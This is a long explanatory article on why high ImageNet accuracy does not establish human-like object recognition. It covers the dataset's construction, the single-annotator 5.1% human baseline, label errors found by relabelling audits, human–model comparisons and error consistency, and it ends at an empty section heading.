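# Why high ImageNet accuracy does not establish human-like recognition

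## ImageNet accuracy and the claim of human-level recognition

ImageNet is the collection of labelled photographs that researchers have most often used to test image classification, in which a computer program names what a photograph shows by choosing from a fixed list of categories. In February 2015 a team at Microsoft reported a program with a lower error rate on ImageNet than the best then recorded for a person, and people have described such programs as "human-level" and "superhuman" ever since. The error rate measures how often a program's answers differ from the images' labels. Two programs with the same rate may fail on different images, give different wrong answers and rely on different features of the picture, so the rate alone cannot show whether a program recognises objects as people do.

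### The dataset and the competition

ImageNet dates from 2009 and takes its categories from WordNet, a database that arranges sets of English synonyms in a hierarchy from general to specific. By August 2014 it held about 14.2 million images in 21,841 categories, according to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014), the organisers' account of the dataset and the yearly competition based on it. The competition began in 2010 and used a subset of 1,000 categories. This subset, also called ImageNet-1k, is what researchers now usually mean by "ImageNet". Its list of categories has not changed since 2012. It has about 1.28 million training images, 50,000 validation images (50 per category), and 100,000 test images whose labels the organisers keep private. Most published scores are based on the validation images.

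To collect and label the images, the organisers sent each category's WordNet synonyms to image search engines, along with translations into languages such as Chinese and Spanish. They then paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to vote on whether each result contained an object from that category. Harder categories needed more votes, so five people might have to agree that an image showed a Burmese cat, but fewer that it showed a cat. An image that passed kept the category of the search as its only label. This label is the ground truth, against which a program's response counts as right or wrong. The organisers did not ask workers which of the 1,000 categories fitted an image best, and many images contain objects from several categories.

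Some of the categories are everyday objects, while others are much more specialised. In 2012 the organisers replaced 90 categories with dog breeds to test finer distinctions, bringing the total number of breeds to 120.

Because each image has a single label, a program can name something that is really there and still be marked wrong. Russakovsky and colleagues give the case of a photograph with a strawberry and an apple in it, labelled "strawberry". A program has no means of telling which of the two fruits the label refers to. The organisers therefore let each program submit five answers per image and counted the image as correct if any of the five matched. If Cᵢ is the stored label of image i, and cᵢ₁ to cᵢ₅ are the five answers, the top-5 error over N images is

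error = (1/N) Σᵢ minⱼ d(cᵢⱼ, Cᵢ)

where d is 0 for a match and 1 otherwise. Top-5 accuracy is one minus this error. Top-1 accuracy uses the first answer only, so it is the share of images where the program's most confident guess is the stored label.

The organisers at first computed a third measure, which penalised mistakes more heavily the further apart the two categories were in the WordNet hierarchy. It penalised confusing two breeds of dog less than mistaking a dog for a container ship. All three measures ranked the competitors in the same order, and from 2012 the organisers kept only the top-5 error because it was the simplest. This was sensible for a contest, but it removed the only score that depended on which wrong answer a program gave.

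The ImageNet competition ended years ago, but its dataset is still in use. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) call top-1 accuracy on ImageNet the most commonly reported metric in visual recognition, though they judge about 12% of the validation labels incorrect. Scores have little room left to rise. *AI Benchmarks Hit Saturation*, an interview published by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), gives the best accuracy for 2021 as 91% and reports a gain of 0.1 percentage points the following year.

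### Three kinds of network

The winning programs of 2010 and 2011 used features that engineers had designed by hand, mostly statistics of edges and colours in small regions of the image. Their top-5 errors were 28.2% and 25.8%. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a neural network that had an error of 16.4%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. A neural network is a long sequence of simple arithmetic operations with adjustable numbers, called weights. To train it, engineers show it labelled examples and change the weights a little at a time so that its outputs move closer to the labels.

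The Toronto entry was a convolutional neural network (CNN). A CNN applies small filters, each covering a patch a few pixels wide, at every position in the image. Further layers apply filters to the previous layer's output, so later layers respond to larger and more complicated patterns. Nearly every team used CNNs in 2013 and 2014. Google's GoogLeNet won in 2014 with a top-5 error of 6.7%. *Building a deeper understanding of images* (Szegedy, 2014) describes the network as a homage to LeNet, an influential earlier CNN.

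Vision transformers and vision-language models are now used alongside CNNs. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and uses an operation called attention to compute how much information each patch should take from every other. Information from opposite corners can combine in the first layer, where a CNN's filters cover only small neighbourhoods. A vision-language model learns from images and text, such as captions collected from the web. It can classify a photograph by comparing it with the names of the categories or, in more recent systems, by writing out an answer, and it may do so without training on ImageNet's labels. Top-1 accuracy is computed the same way for all three kinds of network, using only their answers.

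### One annotator's 5.1%

The human figure came from Andrej Karpathy, a graduate student who shared an office at Stanford with the competition's organisers and was curious about GoogLeNet's result. *What I learned from competing against a ConvNet on ImageNet* (Karpathy, 2014) recounts that GoogLeNet's 6.7% error meant little without a human error rate to compare it with.

The human error rate on ImageNet had not been measured, and it could be above zero even though people had approved all the labels. Karpathy explains that those workers had done a different task. They had answered yes-or-no questions such as "Is this a Border terrier?", whereas a competitor is given no suggested label and must choose from 1,000 categories.

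Karpathy built a web page that let people attempt the competitor's task. It showed a test image next to a list of the 1,000 categories, with related ones, such as motor vehicles, grouped together. Each category name had 13 example photographs from the training set beside it. The annotator could scroll through the list or search it by text, and then clicked on five categories.

It was hard to find someone to do this well. Karpathy considered Mechanical Turk workers, then paid undergraduates, and then recruited lab colleagues who already knew the dataset. A modified version of the page used GoogLeNet's predictions to cut the list to about 100 categories, but people still overlooked the right one, with error rates as high as 13–15%. In the end Karpathy worked alone, practising on 500 validation images and then labelling 1,500 test images. Each image took about a minute on average, or 25 hours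 for the test images alone. Some photographs took only a glance, while breeds of dog, bird or monkey took several minutes.

Karpathy's five choices missed the stored label on 5.1% of the images, and GoogLeNet missed it on 6.8% of the same images. Russakovsky and colleagues, who published the study in their account of the competition, calculate that if the two were equally good, a gap this large in Karpathy's favour would arise by chance with a probability of 0.022.

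A second annotator practised on 100 images and then labelled 258. They missed 12.0%, about twice GoogLeNet's 5.8% on the same images. Close to half of the annotator's errors (48.8%) occurred because they never considered the correct category.

In the first reported comparison of people with a strong network, one person beat the network and the other lost to it. The two people differed by 6.9 points, far more than the 1.7 points between Karpathy and GoogLeNet. Practice probably explains much of the gap between the two people. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) reported that results also varied among five people who tried Karpathy's page without special preparation. Their top-5 accuracy ran from 74% to 89%, with a median of 81%, though they were not a random sample and each stopped when they lost patience. Russakovsky and colleagues also calculated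 a combined error rate for their two annotators on 204 images that both had labelled, counting an image as correct if either person had it right. The combined error was 2.4%, against 4.9% for GoogLeNet.

By February 2015 several groups had reported networks with error rates below 5.1%, and Karpathy added a note to the original post: "Human accuracy is not a point. It lives on a tradeoff curve." People make fewer errors when they put in more effort, and the 5.1% figure reflects how much effort one patient person made. Karpathy thought a group of very dedicated experts might get to about 3%.

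### What the annotator and the network got wrong

Russakovsky and colleagues manually sorted the errors on the 1,500 images by apparent cause. The totals are close, at roughly 76 errors for Karpathy and 102 for GoogLeNet, but the causes differ considerably.

| Apparent cause of the error | Karpathy | GoogLeNet |
|---|---|---|
| Fine distinctions between breeds or species | 28 (37%) | 7 (7%) |
| Annotator unaware that the category existed | 18 (24%) | – |
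| Too few example images to show the category's range | 4 (5%) | – |
| Several listed objects in the image | 12 (16%) | 24 (24%) |
| Very small or thin object | 0 | 22 (21%) |
| Photo filter that changed colour or contrast | 0 | 13 (13%) |
| Drawing, toy, statue or other abstract form | 0 | 6 (6%) |

The first three rows account for about two thirds of Karpathy's errors, and hardly any of them look like failures to see the object. Often he could see the animal clearly but didn't know the name of the breed, or didn't know that the list contained a suitable entry. Once someone pointed the entry out, it was usually obvious that it applied. The third row covers errors caused by having too few example photographs. If all 13 examples of a Kelpie, an Australian sheepdog, show black dogs, an annotator may rule out "Kelpie" for a brown one. A network trained on several hundred Kelpies is less likely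 to be misled this way.

GoogLeNet typically failed on images that the annotator, Karpathy, recognized easily, such as a standing person in sunglasses, an ant on a flower stem, and a quill mostly hidden by the hand holding it. Russakovsky and colleagues suggest that people identify such objects from their surroundings. For example, a few feathers near a writing hand are very likely a quill. The network also failed on a computer-rendered robot scorpion and on the shadow of a child on a swing. Russakovsky and colleagues attribute about 40% of GoogLeNet's errors to small objects, photo filters and abstract forms, and none of Karpathy's errors to these causes.

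This evidence is limited because it covers one person and one network, the error categories were judgements made after the fact, and Karpathy, the annotator, helped write this part of the paper, so the analysis was not independent. Russakovsky and colleagues only suspected that other networks would make similar mistakes, and they expected better engineering to fix some weaknesses, such as sensitivity to filters, more easily than others. Still, the data behind the famous comparison already gave reason to doubt the way people later used it. Karpathy's errors came mostly from not knowing ImageNet's categories well enough, whereas GoogLeNet failed on objects such as sunglasses. A reader who saw only the two error rates would have missed this difference and taken Karpathy and GoogLeNet for near equals on a common task.

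### How 5.1% became "human-level"

He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), at Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing, combined the outputs of six networks and reached a top-5 error of 4.94% on the test set, below Karpathy's figure. They had changed the simple function that each unit of a CNN applies to its input, and had worked out a better way to set the weights before training, which allowed deeper networks to learn. Their paper is titled *Delving Deep into Rectifiers: Surpassing Human-Level Performance on ImageNet Classification*.

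The difference of 0.16 percentage points between 4.94% and 5.1% was weak evidence for a claim about people in general. It corresponds to two or three images in a sample of 1,500, fewer than the five images in Karpathy's sample that Russakovsky and colleagues considered wrongly labelled. With a sample of that size, chance alone could move Karpathy's 5.1% by about a percentage point in either direction. The best single network of the six had an error of 5.71% on the validation images. The result was still an engineering advance, since the winning error of the previous year had been 6.7%, and networks soon had errors well below 5.1%.

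He and colleagues did not make that claim. They describe how the 5.1% arose, including the training, the special web page and the 1,500 images, and state that a better score on this dataset does not show that machine vision is better than human vision at recognising objects in general. They write that machines still made obvious errors on common everyday objects, in cases "trivial for humans". Their own results support this. The network made no top-5 errors in 113 of the 1,000 categories, but it missed 49% of the images labelled "letter opener", 38% of those labelled "spotlight" and 36% of those labelled "restaurant". For one spotlight photograph, its five answers were two kinds of guitar, a banjo, a microphone and a stage. For a restaurant, it listed a goblet, a plate, a candle, red wine and a dining table. Such objects could reasonably appear in these pictures, but He and colleagues include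 the spotlight images among those a person would not find difficult.

The caveat spread less widely than the subtitle. *Microsoft Researchers’ Algorithm Sets ImageNet Challenge Milestone*, Microsoft's announcement by Eckel, repeats the caveat and quotes Jian Sun, one of the researchers, saying that people have no trouble telling a sheep from a cow while computers do better on breeds of sheep. But it opens with a system that had "eclipsed the abilities of people" to classify ImageNet's objects, and it presents Karpathy's score as an error rate that "humans have achieved". Karpathy himself had also used the plural on the public version of the labelling page, which attributes the 5.1% to "our best annotators", though only one annotator had come close to that rate.

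Later surveys used the number as a fixed human benchmark. AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI progress, took 5.1% as its benchmark for trained human performance and classed anything better as "superhuman", while noting that nobody knows how well a highly talented and practised person could do, because people do not take up ImageNet labelling as a pursuit. The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2019* (2019), part of a yearly statistical survey from Stanford, marked human performance on its ImageNet chart, with a footnote warning that the figure represented a single person annotating images and was not representative of people at large. Karpathy's personal website mentions being "jokingly referred to as the reference human for ImageNet". Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) still compares systems with people, plotting top-5 performance on ImageNet as a percentage of a "human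 baseline", and lists ImageNet among the tests on which the best systems match or exceed established human levels.

Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020) used a more careful human baseline in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*. They trained five people over the course of a year and found that only the newest networks of 2020 equalled the best of them. A larger panel gives a fairer estimate of how often people are right, but a network's accuracy score would still be the same whether it failed on the images that people get wrong or on a completely different set.

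The term "human-level" conflates whether a network's answer matches the label stored with the image and whether it is the answer a person would give. One of the photographs that He and colleagues reproduce shows a coucal, a bird of the cuckoo family, which their network named correctly. Most people could say only "bird", so very few would give the correct answer. The reverse happens with the brown Kelpie. A person who has seen only black Kelpies rejects the correct label, and a network that did the same would be marked wrong on ImageNet even though it answered as that person did.

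## What counts as the correct answer

In the coucal and Kelpie examples, the stored label was right and most people would have missed it. Many other ImageNet images have a wrong label, or a label that is only one of several right answers. For these images, a "correct" answer could be one that matches the stored label, one that names something really in the scene, or one that people would give when they look at the picture. Top-1 accuracy measures only the match with the stored label. Since 2020, several teams have relabelled ImageNet to better reflect what the images contain, which has changed both models' scores and how models compare with people.

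### Cases where the meanings diverge

Shankar and colleagues, who relabelled part of the validation set before testing people on it, reproduce a wedding photograph that ImageNet labels "picket fence". The fence is in the background, behind a groom, a bow tie, a suit and a gown, which all have their own ImageNet classes. Top-1 accuracy counts "groom" as an error, although it is probably what most people would mention, and gives full credit for "picket fence", an answer that few people would give.

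Another of their examples is a picture of an African elephant, labelled "African elephant". ImageNet also has a class called "tusker" for any animal with visible tusks, so both labels are correct. Most people would just say "elephant", which isn't one of the 1,000 classes.

A third photograph is labeled "lakeshore", but it does not show whether the water is a lake or the sea. Shankar and colleagues also accept "seashore", since a person who gave that answer would not have misperceived anything.

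One snake photograph is labeled "Saharan horned viper", but it shows a sidewinder, an American snake that evolved to look almost the same. Volkov and colleagues confirmed the species by tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah. A model that answers "horned viper" matches the label but misidentifies the snake, while most people would only answer "snake".

Sometimes the correct label depends on what a word covers. *When does dough become a bagel?* (Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues, 2022) takes its title from a picture of an unbaked bagel, which is labelled "dough" and which a network classified as "bagel". The disagreement is about when the word "bagel" starts to apply, so looking harder at the picture would not settle it. Similarly, annotators working for Volkov and colleagues kept asking whether a toy gun counts as a gun. Volkov and colleagues decided to label such objects with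 the class they imitate and to add a "rendition" tag for toys, drawings and sculptures. For some classes, such as triceratops, every possible image is a rendition.

Better research can correct the sidewinder's label, but somebody has to choose a rule for the bagel and the toy gun, and a model's accuracy will depend partly on that choice.

### How the labels came about

Many of these mismatches stem from how paid workers checked the class that a search query had proposed for each image. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020) point out in *From ImageNet to Image Classification* that the workers never saw the alternatives. They saw a description of one class and a grid of candidate images, and selected every image that contained the object, with instructions to ignore clutter. A worker who did not know that ImageNet has 24 breeds of terrier had no reason to reject a picture of a similar breed.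 Workers also had no reason to reject the wedding photograph, which does contain a picket fence.

Tsipras and colleagues tested how much this procedure could filter out. They took 10,000 validation images, ten per class, and collected about 14 candidate labels for each from the stored label and the top five predictions of ten models. They then asked new workers the original yes-or-no question about every candidate. For nearly 40% of the images, the workers accepted another label at least as often as the stored one. They often accepted as many as ten labels for an image in which they saw a single object. The workers chose far fewer when Tsipras and colleagues showed them the most likely candidates side by side and asked for one label per object. Much of the confusion therefore came from the yes-or-no format. Where workers would accept several labels for an image, the search query had determined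 which one it got.

Vasudevan and colleagues found 797 validation images that are pixel-for-pixel copies of training images, and all 797 have a different label in the training set. The organisers had removed duplicates within each class but not between classes, so when searches for two classes returned the same picture, it entered the dataset under both labels, and workers approved both.

The procedure also shifted the meaning of whole classes. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2024) reports that every validation image in the class "canoe" shows a kayak. WordNet defines a "sunglass" as a lens for starting fires with sunlight, but the images in that class show sunglasses, which also have their own class. An expert who checked the 50 validation images in the class "black-footed ferret" found that only one showed a black-footed ferret. Most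 of the others showed domestic ferrets, a different species.

### How models gain accuracy from labelling habits

If an image has several right answers, a model scores best by guessing which one the search query was. Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, worked out how well a model could do without such guessing. They had collected a new set of acceptable labels Lᵢ for each image i, and imagined an "unbiased oracle" that knows the whole set and picks from it at random. On the n images of a class whose stored label is in the new set, the oracle's expected accuracy is

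(1/n) Σᵢ 1/|Lᵢ|

where |Lᵢ| is the number of acceptable labels. A photograph of a desktop computer usually also shows a monitor and a keyboard, and often a desk. The oracle therefore matches the stored label "desktop computer" only 29.9% of the time. Noisy Student, one of the strongest networks of 2020, matched it 71.1% of the time, and even VGG16, a much older CNN, reached 60.0%. Beyer and colleagues compared models with the oracle on 253 classes that often share images with other classes, leaving out fine-grained animal classes, and the best networks beat it across the range.

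Models often give the stored label even when people see a different object as the main one. Tsipras and colleagues asked workers to name the main object in each of 10,000 images. Of these images, 2,156 contained objects from more than one class, and in 650 of those most workers chose a main object other than the labelled one. Models still gave the stored label on such images much more often than a random choice among the objects would, so picking the main object as a person would does not fully explain their preference for the labelled object. For example, in images labelled "pickelhaube", a spiked German helmet, workers tended to see a military uniform as the main object, but the models answered "pickelhaube". Tsipras and colleagues suggest that the models had learned that uniforms often appear in images labelled "pickelhaube", while pickelhaubes rarely appear in images labelled as uniforms.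 A model can raise its accuracy by using this regularity in ImageNet, which has little to do with what people notice.

Beyer and colleagues also found that gains on the original labels had begun to carry over less to the new ones. An extra percentage point on the original labels came with a gain of 0.86 points on the new labels among the weaker half of their models, but only 0.51 among the stronger half. Two of the best networks matched the new labels slightly more often than the original labels did, at 90.5% against 90.0%.

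*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) compared 34 networks on 1,428 validation images for which workers had agreed on a replacement label. The large network NASNet ranked first on the original labels and 29th on the corrected ones, while the small network ResNet-18 rose from last to first. Northcutt and colleagues suggest that large networks reproduce systematic label errors more closely. However, they used ResNet-50, a network related to ResNet-18, to flag suspicious images and propose replacement labels, which probably favoured networks similar to it. ResNet-50 rose to second place. Over the whole validation set, correcting the labels left the ranking of the 34 networks largely unchanged.

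### What the audits found

The usual remedy is to let an image have several correct labels. Multi-label accuracy over N images is

(1/N) Σᵢ [pᵢ ∈ Lᵢ]

where pᵢ is the model's first answer, Lᵢ is the set of labels judged valid for image i, and the bracket is 1 if the answer is in the set and 0 if not. Shankar and colleagues prefer this to top-5 accuracy, which can make fine distinctions trivial. ImageNet has five classes of turtle, so a model that recognises a turtle can list all five and be sure of a match. For the 72 models they tested, multi-label accuracy was typically 8.9 points higher than top-1 accuracy and 7.4 points lower than top-5.

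The validity of the score depends on the label sets, and five teams have built them in different ways.

| Audit | Images checked | Method | Images with several valid labels | Stored label judged wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beyer and colleagues ("ReaL") | 50,000 | Five crowd workers judged classes proposed by six models; where all six agreed with the stored label, it stayed | 14.9% | 10.0% of images that kept any label |
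| Shankar and colleagues | 20,000 | Three trained reviewers judged every first answer given by 72 models | 18.2% | About 2% |
| Tsipras and colleagues | 10,000 | Crowd workers chose one class per object from candidates proposed by ten models | 21.6% | About 15% |
| Northcutt and colleagues | 5,440, flagged by software | Five crowd workers compared the stored label with one alternative | 597 images | 5.8% of all 50,000; nearer 20% after expert review |
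| Volkov and colleagues ("ReImageNet") | 50,000 | Seven trained annotators drew a box around each noticeable object, with suggestions from models | 33.3% | About 12%, including 3.8% with no object from any ImageNet class |

The wrong-label figures for Shankar and Tsipras follow from counts that Volkov and colleagues published in August 2026 after comparing their own labels with the earlier sets.

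The estimates differ partly because the teams counted different things as errors. Northcutt and colleagues treated an image as mislabelled if reviewers saw both the object named by the stored label and the alternative. Such images make up more than half (9.1 of 16.0 percentage points) of the errors their experts found among images the software had not flagged. Excluding images that show both objects lowers the estimate from 20% to about 9%. Beyer and colleagues' estimate rises from 10.0% to 15.7% if the 3,163 images for which their workers accepted no label are counted as errors.

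The share of images with several labels depends on how closely the annotators look. Volkov and colleagues first asked annotators to label every visible object, and the annotators zoomed in to find T-shirts and car wheels a few dozen pixels across. The team later restricted the task to objects that stand out at first viewing, but they think the early rule helps explain why their figure is so much higher than others. In one photograph labelled "computer mouse", they list eight objects, including a space bar, a sweatshirt and a window shade. The earlier teams relied on models to propose candidate labels, so an object that no model had named could not get a label.

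Annotators also need to know what a class means. All 50 "canoe" labels in the validation set are wrong by WordNet's definition, but right if "canoe" is just the name of a class that contains kayaks. Volkov and colleagues generally renamed a class to fit its images rather than discard the images, so their 12% is a lenient count in this respect. Expertise also matters, since seven non-specialists with access to a wildlife website will miss errors that a zoologist would catch. In an earlier test, the team's trained annotators reviewed difficult images on which they and GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, had disagreed, and they changed or extended their own labels about half the time.

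Because the audits involve so many choices, they often disagree on individual images. Kisel and colleagues compared the labels from four of the earlier projects and found that more than one project had reviewed 57.2% of the validation images. Only 33% of the validation set had identical labels from every team that had reviewed the image. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) reports that ReaL and ReImageNet agree on whether the stored label is right for 86% of images, but two audits that rejected 15.7% and 11.1% of the labels at random would already agree on about 77%. The audits are good evidence that roughly one stored label in ten is wrong, but much weaker evidence about which ones.

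### Apparent mistakes and hard images

Because the early label sets came from the answers of older models, a newer model could give a correct answer that nobody had reviewed. In 2022, Vasudevan and colleagues looked for such cases by having a panel of five researchers examine all 676 apparent mistakes made by ViT-3B, a large vision transformer. The model had a top-1 accuracy of 89.5% and a multi-label accuracy of 96.3% on Shankar and colleagues' labels.

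The work was slow. In one image, the model had answered "taxi" for a yellow car with no taxi sign. The panel confirmed the answer by recognising a bridge in the background, working out which city it was in, and finding pictures of the city's taxis with the same car model and number plate. The panel decided that 298 of the 676 cases (44%) were not clear mistakes, because the answer was correct, the image was unclear or there was a problem with the stored label. The model's multi-label accuracy rose to 97.9%.

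The remaining 378 mistakes were real, and about 40% of them were "major", meaning that a person who understood the classes would find them obviously wrong. In one, the model mistook pieces of dough for a jigsaw puzzle. In about 78% of the 378, the model confused similar things, such as two breeds of dog, or a hamster and a chinchilla, which has no ImageNet class. In another 14%, the model seems to have relied on the surroundings, for example by answering "desktop computer" for a desk with a mouse and a monitor but no computer in view. The old labels therefore understated the model's accuracy and made its real mistakes hard to tell apart from correct answers that had been marked wrong.

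The same problem affects test sets that researchers try to make hard by collecting images on which models fail, because models also fail consistently when the label is wrong. In November 2026 Guo measured the effect with 66 publicly available networks trained on ImageNet's labels. All 66 missed 1,892 of the 50,000 validation images. Of the missed images with a definite ReImageNet annotation, 61% had a wrong label, compared with 11.1% in the whole set. Another 26% had a correct label but showed several labelled objects. Only 11% were correctly labelled images of a single object, the kind a hard test set is meant to contain.

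Guo then audited two published test sets of this type. ImageNet-Hard consists of images that CLIP, a vision-language model, misclassified in all 324 zoomed and shifted crops. About half of the images come from ImageNet, and according to the ReImageNet annotations, the test accepts no correct label for 32% of that half. ImageNet-A consists of web images that a ResNet-50 misclassified. One annotator, who did not see any model's answers, judged 10% of 140 of these images mislabelled, no more than in ImageNet itself. The annotator could not decide on another 60, so the true share across all 200 may lie anywhere between 7% and 37%. When ImageNet-A was made, people selected clear pictures of single objects from the images the models had failed on, which may have removed many bad labels.

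Most of Guo's 1,892 images, which all the networks miss, are probably mislabeled. Disagreement between people and the networks about these images therefore wouldn't prove that networks see differently from people.

### People and models on the same labels

The best-known human score on ImageNet is Karpathy's 5.1% error, which counted an answer as correct if any of his five guesses matched the image's single stored label. Shankar and colleagues used a different score and tested five people instead of one, all of them co-authors of the paper. The five trained on 3,000 validation images, wrote a guide to 431 of the classes, and consulted a dog-show judge about difficult breeds. Each then labelled 2,000 images, giving one answer per image in a median of 26 seconds, and could refer to 100 example photographs of each class. Three of the five had already reviewed the test images during the relabelling,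 so the team waited six months before starting the training. The other two had never seen the images.

Half of the test images came from ImageNetV2, a second test set that several of the same researchers built in 2019 by repeating ImageNet's collection procedure as closely as they could. The table gives multi-label accuracy in per cent, first for all classes and then for the 590 classes of inanimate objects.

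| | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet, objects | ImageNetV2, objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person A | 91.9 | 91.1 | 97.0 | 96.7 |
| Person B | 94.7 | 93.9 | 98.3 | 97.8 |
| Person C | 96.2 | 96.7 | 99.1 | 99.8 |
| Person D | 95.7 | 94.8 | 98.8 | 98.4 |
| Person E | 97.3 | 96.5 | 98.8 | 97.0 |
| ResNet-50 | 84.2 | 75.7 | 82.5 | 72.8 |
| AdvProp | 93.6 | 88.3 | 92.3 | 86.7 |
| FixRes | 95.5 | 89.6 | 95.0 | 89.1 |

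FixRes, a CNN trained on a billion Instagram images, was the best model in the study. On ImageNet as a whole, it was more accurate than two of the five people and close to a third. On objects it was less accurate than all five, because the people made most of their mistakes on animals, especially dogs. By multi-label accuracy, the five people were 3 to 9 points better than the networks of early 2015, when claims of superhuman performance first appeared.

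On ImageNetV2, every person stayed within a point of their ImageNet score, while the three models lost between 5 and 8 points. Beyer and colleagues cite later work that traced the models' drop to an unintended statistical bias in how the new images were selected. That bias would make ImageNetV2 a less faithful copy of ImageNet than intended, but the people labelled the same images and their accuracy barely changed. Wrong labels are unlikely to explain the difference either. Vasudevan and colleagues reviewed 100 of ViT-3B's apparent mistakes on ImageNetV2 and found that 47 were not clear mistakes, about the same proportion as on ImageNet.

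Two years later the ranking had changed again. Using their revised labels, Vasudevan and colleagues scored Person E at 97.4%, ViT-3B at 97.8% and Greedy Soups, a model made by averaging the weights of several networks, at 98.6%. On objects the person still led Greedy Soups by 99.0% to 98.8%, a difference of about one image out of roughly 590. The comparison also favours the models, because the panel reviewed the models' apparent mistakes but not the person's. These results suggest that by 2022 the best models labelled ImageNet images about as accurately as the best trained person, and labelled animals more accurately.

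### Where models stand on corrected labels

The newest scores come from Volkov and colleagues, who tested ten models on ReImageNet and four of them also on the earlier label sets. EVA-02, a vision transformer trained on ImageNet's labels, scored highest. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemma 4, both general-purpose vision-language models, answered in free text, and a separate program matched each answer to the nearest class name. The table gives the percentage of images each model got right. The rows cover different numbers of images because each team checked its own selection and some images have no valid label.

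| Rule for a correct answer | EVA-02 | GPT-5.4 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original stored label | 90.7 | 71.3 | 68.3 |
| Any valid label, Tsipras and colleagues | 84.7 | 73.9 | 71.8 |
| Any valid label, ReaL | 91.4 | 77.5 | 74.7 |
| Any valid label, ReImageNet | 91.4 | 77.6 | 74.9 |
| Any valid label, Shankar and colleagues | 96.3 | 78.2 | 75.2 |
| ReImageNet, only single-label images whose stored label is wrong | 35.6 | 46.1 | 45.9 |
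| ReImageNet, label of the dominant object | 74.3 | 79.6 | 82.0 |

EVA-02's score varies by almost 12 points between audits that were all meant to record what is in the images. A reported multi-label accuracy of 96% therefore means little unless the label set is specified. Volkov and colleagues report no human scores on ReImageNet, so the comparison with people still relies on the older labels.

On images that contain at least one ImageNet class, replacing the stored labels with ReImageNet's raised GPT-5.4's accuracy by 5.1 points and EVA-02's by 0.05. On images with a single valid label that differs from the stored one, EVA-02 fell behind both general-purpose models. One would expect this if EVA-02 had learned ImageNet's labelling habits along with its classes. However, the annotators saw suggestions from vision-language models while checking some of the labels, which may have favoured models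 of that kind.

The low scores of the general-purpose models do not show that they recognise less, because they have to answer in ImageNet's odd vocabulary. Kisel and colleagues tested OpenCLIP, a vision-language model that classifies by comparing an image with class names. Renaming "canoe" to "kayak" raised its accuracy on that class from 48% to 100%. Renaming "sorrel", which in ImageNet means a reddish horse, to "common sorrel horse" raised it from 0% to 98%. Under the original names, the model lost points for using the words as most people do. GPT-5.4 is also no longer new, and Guo's audit used a later OpenAI model, GPT-6.1 Sol, to help judge labels.

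### What better labels leave unmeasured

Relabelling makes accuracy a better measure of whether a model's answer is true of the image. It does much less to show whether people would give that answer. Multi-label accuracy gives "picket fence" and "groom" the same credit if both are in the image. A model could get a perfect score by always naming the least noticeable object, even though people don't describe pictures that way.

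The last row of the table counts only answers that name an object a person notices immediately, as marked by Volkov and colleagues' annotators. It covers 323 images that have several labels but whose immediately noticeable objects all belong to one class. Gemma 4 has the lowest multi-label accuracy of the ten models on ReImageNet, but this definition of a correct answer moves it to first place. The sample is small, with a margin of error of about four points for each model, and a few annotators decided what was noticeable.

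Tsipras and colleagues showed workers the models' answers and the stored labels, and for the best models of 2020 the workers accepted the two about equally often. But accepting an answer is a weaker test than choosing one. Asked the same yes-or-no question, workers approved up to ten classes for a single object. When they instead chose a label for the main object from a short list that included the stored label, they chose the stored one on only about 80% of the images. A set of valid labels also doesn't record how many people would give each answer, which some researchers use to train models.

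The human scores have a similar limitation. The five people Shankar and colleagues tested had studied ImageNet's classes for weeks and worked from a written guide. Their scores of 91.9% to 97.3% therefore measure how well people can give ImageNet's answers after training, rather than what they would have said unprompted.

Even with carefully reviewed labels, an accuracy score does not show which images an observer gets wrong. In Shankar and colleagues' study, all five people missed the same 10 of the 2,000 test images, nine showing dogs and one a monkey. All 72 models missed the same 27, of which 19 showed objects, including a cup, a nail and a spotlight. Only two images, both of dogs, were in both sets.

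## Why equal accuracy does not imply the same way of recognising

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, argued that accuracy cannot show whether two observers share a strategy, meaning the procedure by which a person or a program gets from an image to an answer. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Accuracy fixes how many errors an observer makes, but not which images they fall on.
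2. Two observers who use the same strategy should tend to fail on the same images.
3. Equal accuracy therefore leaves open whether two observers share a strategy. If their errors coincide no more often than chance would produce, or less often, this counts against a shared strategy.

The claim about accuracy is simple arithmetic, but the claim that a shared strategy produces shared errors is an assumption about how observers work. Most of the objections are to that assumption.

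### Ten errors in a hundred

Suppose two systems classify the same 100 images and each misclassifies 10. Both are 90% accurate, but they may share all, some or none of their errors.

| Errors in common | Both right | Only one right | Both wrong | Same outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 20 | 0 | 80 |
| 1 | 81 | 18 | 1 | 82 |
| 5 | 85 | 10 | 5 | 90 |
| 10 | 90 | 0 | 10 | 100 |

If the two systems' errors are independent, one system's failure on an image doesn't change the chance that the other will fail on it. The second system then has a 10% chance of misclassifying each of the 10 images the first system gets wrong, so they are expected to share 10 × 0.1 = 1 error.

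The last column shows why simple agreement is misleading. Two systems that never fail on the same image still agree on 80 of 100 images, because both are usually right. Geirhos and colleagues therefore use error consistency (κ), which corrects for the agreement expected by chance given the two systems' accuracies.

The number of shared errors also varies by chance. If each system's 10 errors fell at random, the two would have no errors in common about a third of the time, and four or more in common less than 1% of the time. Four shared errors would therefore be good evidence that something makes the same images hard for both systems, but none would be weak evidence that they fail on opposite kinds of image, since that often happens by chance. With 1,000 images and 100 errors each, independent systems would share 10 errors on average, and finding none would be very surprising.

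### Predicting averages and predicting single answers

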